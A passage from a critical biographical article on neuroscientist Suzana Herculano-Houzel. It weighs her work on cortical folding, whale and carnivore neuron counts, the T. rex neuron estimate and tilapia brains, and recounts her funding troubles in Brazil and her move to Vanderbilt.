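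Here *A* is the total surface area of the cortex, including the parts hidden in the folds, and *T* is its average thickness. *E* is the exposed area, roughly what a tight wrapping would touch, and *k* is a constant that is about the same for all species. The formula does not include the number of neurons. The degree of folding is *A* ÷ *E*, which doubles if the area grows 32 times at a fixed thickness and falls by about 24% if the thickness doubles at a fixed area.

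Mota and Herculano-Houzel derived the relation by assuming that a growing cortex, pulled by its nerve fibres, settles into the shape that minimises its effective free energy. They tested the formula on 62 species (Medical Xpress, 2015) and found that crumpled balls of paper follow the same relation. The neuroscientist Martín Cammarota told Pesquisa FAPESP that the study was interesting but needed more experiments. Herculano-Houzel said the team planned to look at how folds form during development, which would test the mechanism more directly than studying adult brains can.

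*Science* published two critical comments on the model the following year. Lewitus, Kelava and colleagues (2016) argued that the model's assumptions conflict with experiments and that it does not fit the data accurately. De Lussanet de la Sablonière (2016) argued that the model reduces to the proportion of grey matter multiplied by the folding index, and that this simpler relation fits the data better. Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2016) replied to both in the same journal.

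The second criticism is harder to dismiss, because if a relation with no physics in it fits as well or better, the fit cannot establish the mechanism. Mota's group has continued this research, including work on ageing and Alzheimer's disease, but according to Zakaib's *Cortical Folds Loosen in Aging and Disease*, the group and its collaborators are still looking for measurable sources of the tension on the cortex.

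### The talk and the book

Herculano-Houzel first put the argument together for a large audience in June 2013, in a talk called "What is so special about the human brain?" at the TEDGlobal conference in Edinburgh. She covered the counting method, the difference between rodents and primates, the 86 billion neurons, the energy they use, and cooking. The elephant and folding papers had not yet appeared.

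In *The Human Advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel uses "primate advantage" for the dense packing of neurons that lets a primate cortex hold more of them than a rodent cortex of the same size. Humans share that advantage with every monkey. In her account, humans also got enough energy to support more neurons than any other primate could, first by preparing food with stone tools and then by cooking it. She prefers to call the result "remarkable" rather than "special". In an interview summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel discusses the formation of remarkable brains*, she credited "whatever trick our ancestors used" to get more calories in less time, which is a broader claim than cooking alone and easier to defend.

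Vanderbilt called the book critically acclaimed, but it was her employer by then. Kaas, a collaborator, called her "absolutely innovative" in interpreting the counts. Specialists' responses to the separate papers are a better guide to the book's strength. The scaling rules are based on counts from dozens of species, but the argument linking neurons' high energy use to cooking depends on a model that Isler rejected and Wrangham thought incomplete.

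### Whales

The argument also depends on humans having more cortical neurons than any other animal, and whales are the obvious possible exception. Researchers using stereology had reported about 13 billion for the minke whale, 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale. The pilot whale figure is more than twice the 16 billion in Herculano-Houzel's human count, and well above the 19 to 26 billion that stereology gives for humans.

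*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a male minke whale killed in Iceland's commercial hunt had 57.5 billion neurons in its brain, but only 3.2 billion in its cortex. The team, which included Herculano-Houzel, dissolved half the brain and doubled the counts. The rule for non-primate mammals predicts 3.4 billion neurons for a cortex of that mass, and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion. Herculano-Houzel edits the journal that published the study, and the journal excluded her from the paper's review.

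The new count is a quarter of the earlier one for the same species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse sampling in the earlier study, which used 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. They estimate that this is less than one neuron per sampling site. That is a small sample for such a large and uneven cortex, but it does not fully explain the gap. The random error on a count of 215 is only about 7%. Poorly placed samples could add much more error, but they should make some estimates too low and others too high, and the whale estimates are all high.

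The team also argues that its method must have worked because its figure for non-neuronal cells agrees with the earlier count of glia. That check is too coarse, because 9.6 billion neurons missed by the stain would have been counted among the 133 billion non-neuronal cells in the cortex, raising that total by only about 7%. The stain labeled 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum, about what the scaling rule predicts, which is some evidence against such a failure. The best test would be careful stereology on the left half of the brain, which the team kept for other studies, much as Miller and colleagues used the two hemispheres of one chimpanzee.

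An older count, made by Donald Tower in the 1950s, falls in between. He found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram in the cortex of a fin whale, compared with 2,367 in the new minke study. At Tower's density, the minke's grey matter would have 7 or 8 billion neurons, about half the human number. Even the stereological estimate of 13 billion for the minke is below the human number.

Only the pilot whale clearly threatens the claim that humans have the most cortical neurons, and nobody has counted its neurons with the isotropic fractionator. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict 3 billion from its brain mass. Such predictions can be far off. The same paper's primate formula gives humans 24.5 billion cortical neurons, 50% more than the actual count. But an error of that size would still leave the pilot whale far below the human count of 16 billion. The larger uncertainty is whether the rule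 applies to pilot whales at all, because the minke is a baleen whale, while pilot whales and dolphins are toothed whales. The evidence favours the claim, but a direct count in a toothed whale could still overturn it.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that the minke's cognitive ability probably falls between that of monkeys and great apes, if its neurons work as well as theirs. They also give reasons to doubt that its neurons do, since these have shorter branches and fewer contact points than those of the giraffe, a relative with a much smaller brain. If neurons differ that much between species, even accurate counts are not enough to rank animals by intelligence.

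## Leaving Brazil and working at Vanderbilt, 2015–2026

In August 2015, a month after *Science* published her paper on cortical folding, Herculano-Houzel told the magazine *Época* that her laboratory at UFRJ, where she had a group of 15 scientists, had run out of money and stopped work. In November 2014, CNPq had approved R$50,000 for three years of research, but it had paid only R$6,000. The rest depended on federal funds that the government had since cut. Faperj, the Rio de Janeiro state funding agency, had approved two more projects without setting an amount or a date. She said she had kept the laboratory going for eight months with more than R$15,000 of her own money (Kokay, 2015).

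She complained about the level of funding as well as the cuts. Over 11 years, federal and state agencies had given her nearly R$800,000, or about R$6,000 a month. A colleague who grew cells could spend a month's funding on one litre of imported culture medium. She estimated that researchers abroad received at least ten times as much, though she noted that foreign grants also have to cover salaries.

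She had a US$300,000 award from the James S. McDonnell Foundation in the United States, but its terms required UFRJ to manage the money. The university changed the dollars into reais when they arrived and back into dollars whenever she bought foreign supplies. By then the real had fallen so far that the US$300,000 was worth only US$160,000. Public spending rules also required her to buy the cheapest reagents. She wanted to use the award to hire a specialist in metabolism, but UFRJ recruits only through public examinations.

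In October she asked the public for R$100,000 on Kickante, a Brazilian crowdfunding site. That was about 16 months of her average government funding. Thaisa Galvão's *Enquanto milhões foram liberados para Nicolelis, neurocientista faz campanha para arrecadar dinheiro* (2015) reproduces Gizmodo Brasil's report on the campaign. Donors could give as little as R$20, and the rewards ranged from a thank-you email to a signed book or a visit to the laboratory. She told Gizmodo Brasil that her group averaged eight papers a year. That can only describe its later years, because 46 papers in about 11 years is roughly four a year.

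### The argument over leaving

She moved to Vanderbilt in May 2016, ten years after Kaas had first invited her there. In an interview with the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* that month, she blamed the way Brazil employs scientists as well as the lack of money. She argued that researchers on institutional salaries had little to gain or lose from how much they produced, and that this held back anyone who wanted to stand out. She had already told Kokay that the government boasted of the number of doctorates while paying for mediocre science. She also attacked Science without Borders, a federal programme that sent undergraduates abroad for a year, because she wanted money to bring young foreign researchers to Brazil instead. She claimed that most of the students went as tourists, but she based this on what some of them had said, which is thin evidence about a national programme.

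Stevens Rehen, a stem-cell researcher at UFRJ who had known her since college, disagreed with her about what researchers could still do in Brazil. He said in the Brazilian Society of Tropical Medicine's article *Despite the dramatic moment, it is possible to perform good science* (2016) that they could do good work if they found more than one source of funds. But he called her criticisms relevant and said they could not be ignored. His team had recently shown that the Zika virus cut the growth of laboratory-grown "mini-brains" by 40%. She had named his research as one of Brazil's islands of excellence, and pointed out that a private institute, D'Or, paid for it.

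They mostly agreed about public funding but disagreed about whether a scientist could work around its limits. Her own career is some evidence for Rehen's side, since she had done her best-known work in Rio. She told Kokay that she had managed it only because her questions were basic and her counting method was cheap, and that molecular genetics, for example, would have been unthinkable.

By January 2017, Faperj was US$150 million behind on its grants and had cut off 3,670 projects in two years, as Escobar (2017) reported for *Science* in *Facing 'doomsday' scenario, scientists consider fleeing Brazil*. Rehen now said he knew many people who wanted to leave. Faperj owed him more than US$475,000, and he had lost three postdoctoral researchers in a year, though his laboratory was still publishing with money saved before 2015. Herculano-Houzel told Escobar that some colleagues had called her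 a deserter for urging others to go, but she still said that people "should leave if they can."

### Dogs, cats and one bear

Her first widely noticed study after the move still depended on UFRJ, in Rio. Débora Jardim-Messeder, who worked there, was the first author and Herculano-Houzel the last, and the university's ethics committee had approved the use of brains from a cat and two dogs, donated by the animals' owners. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) asked whether carnivores have more cortical neurons than the animals they hunt. Carnivores might need more neurons to outwit their prey, but hunting large prey uses a lot of energy and often fails, so a big predator might not get enough energy to sustain them.

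They counted the cells in one half of each brain and doubled the result. They had two ferrets, two raccoons and two dogs, but only one animal from each of the other species.

| Species | Mass of cortex (grams) | Neurons in cortex (millions) | Neurons per milligram |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ferret | 3.1 | 39 | 12,473 |
| Banded mongoose | 9.3 | 116 | 12,462 |
| Cat | 24.2 | 250 | 10,334 |
| Raccoon | 24.5 | 438 | 18,510 |
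| Dog | 65.5 | 528 | 8,061 |
| Striped hyena | 67.5 | 495 | 7,343 |
| Lion | 139.9 | 545 | 3,897 |
| Brown bear | 222.0 | 251 | 1,130 |

Most of the predators fitted the scaling rule for other non-primates, including hoofed prey animals, and so had no advantage over their prey. Among the carnivores, the number of cortical neurons stopped rising at about the size of a dog, and the bear had no more cortical neurons than the cat. The raccoon had almost as many as a dog in a cortex the size of a cat's, a neuron density close to that of primates.

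The paper's title claims more than the table supports. The two dogs averaged slightly fewer cortical neurons than the lion. The highest count came from a golden retriever with 627 million (623 million elsewhere in the paper), while the other dog, a small mongrel, had 429 million, fewer than one of the raccoons had. The retriever's count was 15% higher than the lion's, but the team says only that the counting error for each animal is below 10%, so it is uncertain which of the two had more. The title is also true only of the cortex. In the whole brain, the bear had 9.6 billion neurons and the dogs averaged 2.3 billion.

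The bear is the most surprising result and the one that most needs checking in a second animal. Its cortex had about 250 million neurons, whereas the non-primate rule, starting from the cat, predicts about 1 billion for a cortex of that size. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues doubt that the stain failed, because the number of non-neuronal cells was normal. As with the minke whale, this check is too coarse, since 750 million neurons miscounted as non-neuronal cells would have raised that number by only about 8%. The bear's cerebellum is better evidence that the stain worked, because the neuron count there was as expected. The cortex was also unusually thin for its surface area, which the team takes as a sign that it had lost neurons after growing to full size. They attribute the loss to the energy demands of a large body. They studied only one zoo bear, so they could not rule out that it was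 abnormal.

Newspaper readers wanted to know how dogs compared with cats. The team predicted "more complex and flexible cognition" in dogs of the sizes they had examined than in cats, but conceded that nobody had systematically compared the two species directly and that cat owners would be right to protest. They added that a cat-sized dog with a cat-sized brain might have no more cortical neurons than a cat.

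### Intelligence as flexibility

Two years later, Herculano-Houzel proposed a definition of intelligence in her column for *Folha de S.Paulo*. She had written the column every two weeks since 2006, mostly about the neuroscience of everyday life, and continued it after moving to Nashville. According to an undated biography from Bordeaux Neurocampus, she had written more than 270 columns as the series neared its 11th year.

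In *Prefiro não ter princípios* ("I'd Rather Not Have Principles"), published on 27 August 2019, Herculano-Houzel (2019) defined intelligence as flexibility, the capacity to take past facts, new facts and possible futures into account and to change one's thoughts and actions accordingly. She had first proposed the definition two weeks earlier and was still trying it out. She applied it to casuistry, which settles a hard case by comparing its details with those of easier ones instead of applying a general rule. Someone who supports free markets on principle, she wrote, might applaud selling Amazonian land to the highest bidder whatever the consequences. She compared principles to fixed circuits, which she said produce only rigid behaviour, like that of an amoeba.

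One practical advantage of her definition is that researchers can test for flexibility in a dog or a crow without knowing anything about its neurons. But the definition is incomplete, because an animal that changed course at every new fact would be very flexible but not clever. She partly deals with this by adding that good decisions keep other decisions open. She also keeps "values and goals", which have to stay fairly steady to guide anything, so they differ less from principles than her title suggests.

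### The neurons of *Tyrannosaurus rex*

In January 2023 Herculano-Houzel tried to infer the cognitive flexibility of dinosaurs, which nobody can test, from neuron numbers. She estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had 3.3 billion neurons in its telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the counterpart of our cerebral cortex. That is about as many as a baboon has. She wrote of "macaque- or baboon-like cognition", and ScienceAlert reported that she had said on Twitter that the animal had the capacity to make tools and lived long enough "to build a culture".

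Fossils preserve the cavity that held the brain but not the brain itself. Her estimate therefore needed several steps:

1. Take the volume of the cavity as the size of the brain. For one *T. rex* skull, this gave 343 grams.
2. Plot brain mass against body mass. The theropods, the mostly meat-eating group that includes *T. rex* and the ancestors of birds, lined up with living birds. Most other dinosaurs lined up with living reptiles.
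3. Assume that theropods also had the neuronal density of birds such as ostriches, chickens and pigeons, and calculate the number of neurons from the scaling rule for those birds.

The third step matters a great deal because neuron density varies between groups. A painted turtle, a short-tailed shrew and a goldcrest (a songbird) all have brains of about 0.37 grams, but the turtle has 14 million neurons, the shrew 59 million and the goldcrest 164 million.

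In 2024, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues challenged all three steps in *How smart was T. rex?* A crocodilian's brain cavity also holds membranes, fluid and blood vessels, and in large adults the brain fills only 31 to 42% of it. The shape of most dinosaur skulls suggests a similar arrangement. If so, the same *T. rex* had a brain of 118 to 160 grams. Its brain size relative to its body would then match the pattern in reptiles rather than birds, which removes the reason for assuming it had a bird's neuronal density. Only the theropods closest to birds had birdlike brains for their size.

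Herculano-Houzel had also used relative brain size to decide which animals were warm-blooded. Caspar and colleagues point out that she classed one of *Rhamphorhynchus muensteri* and *Rhamphorhynchus gemmingi* as warm-blooded and the other as cold-blooded, though specialists have long regarded these flying reptiles as one species.

They calculated new scaling rules that allow for how closely the living species are related, a correction that she had again left out, though this time she was making a prediction. With brain mass in grams, their rules come to:

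Birds: neurons = 41.9 million × (brain mass)^0.717

Reptiles: neurons = 12.3 million × (brain mass)^0.655

For a brain of 160 grams, the bird rule gives about 1.6 billion neurons and the reptile rule about 340 million. The full set of estimates for this skull is:

| Estimate | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons by reptile rule (millions) | Neurons by bird rule (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Herculano-Houzel | 343 | 446 | 3,289 |
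| Caspar and colleagues | 118–160 | 280–342 | 1,283–1,595 |

Brain size therefore accounts for less of the disagreement than the choice between the bird and reptile rules. Reducing the brain from 343 to 160 grams lowers the new bird rule's neuron estimate by about 40%, while switching from the bird rule to the reptile rule divides the estimate by nearly five. A fossil skull gives no direct evidence of neuron density. Still, the baboon comparison holds only if the brain filled the skull and had a bird's neuron density, and the brain probably did not fill the skull.

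According to Sciworthy, Herculano-Houzel had acknowledged part of the problem, noting that she might have overestimated the size of theropod brains because her sources assumed they filled the whole cavity. She did not include this caution in her announcement on Twitter. Balanoff and Morhardt, two specialists in dinosaur brains, told Novak (2024), for *The Tyrannosaurus rex May Have Had More Brains Than You Think*, that the comparison with baboons was a stretch. Balanoff's opinion carries particular weight because a 2013 paper by Balanoff's team had proposed that the brain filled the cavity. Balanoff did think that researchers might one day estimate how many neurons a dinosaur had.

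Jensen and colleagues later disputed the critique, but their commentary offers little support for Herculano-Houzel's figure. They agreed with her that the number of neurons in the telencephalon is a useful guide to cognition, but argued that nobody can estimate a dinosaur's brain size or neuronal density precisely enough to get a reliable neuron count. Their main objection to the critique was that warm-blooded animals need better ways of finding food, so *T. rex* should have evolved a brain unlike a reptile's.

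Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) replied in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that the fossils do not show this pattern. For example, ichthyosaurs and plesiosaurs were probably warm-blooded, but their forebrains look unexceptional. They admitted that their own brain size estimates are hard to check and that they should have defined phrases such as "crocodile-like cognition" more clearly. They also noted that neuron counts tend to rise with body size in birds and mammals, so even if her estimate is right, a high count in an animal weighing several tonnes would not have to mean unusual intelligence.

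### Fish of different sizes

Herculano-Houzel took part in two studies in 2025 as a member of a larger team. One was the whale count. The other, from Portugal, had Magda Teles as first author, Herculano-Houzel as third of four, and Rui Oliveira as last. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* (Teles, Melo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the rules that hold between species also hold between members of one species.

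In an earlier study of 19 mice, those with bigger brains did not reliably have more neurons, and other researchers found much the same in 66 chickens. But mice and chickens vary little in size, which makes a relationship hard to detect. Mozambique tilapia keep growing as adults and grow more slowly in crowded water, so the team could vary their size by crowding them. They put newly hatched fish into four identical tanks, with 15, 30, 60 or 120 to a tank, and gave them as much food as they wanted. They took ten fish from each tank at five months and ten more at twelve. The 80 fish weighed between 0.1 and 33.5 grams.

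Fish from less crowded tanks had bigger bodies, bigger brains and more neurons, at about the same neuron density, which resembled the pattern seen between species. Within each tank, bigger fish still had bigger brains, but the fish with more neurons did not have bigger brains or bodies; their neurons were packed more tightly.

Teles and colleagues suggest that a change in living conditions can alter body size, brain size and neuron number together in a single generation, before natural selection has acted. They propose that larger brains may have evolved through such changes rather than through selection of the biggest-brained individuals in a population. However, female guppies from lines that researchers bred for large brains also have more neurons, which is some evidence against this proposal.

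The experiment had only one tank for each level of crowding, so any other difference between the tanks would look like an effect of crowding. After taking the first ten fish from the least crowded tank, the team replaced them with the largest fish from two other tanks, so some of the size difference at twelve months came from this selection. The selection did not affect the five-month fish, which also had larger brains and more neurons in the less crowded tanks.

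In the tilapia paper, Herculano-Houzel lists her affiliations as Vanderbilt's Department of Psychology and the Vanderbilt Brain Institute. *The Journal of Comparative Neurology* published that paper, the *T. rex* estimate and the whale count. She is now the journal's editor-in-chief, reportedly the first woman to hold the position.
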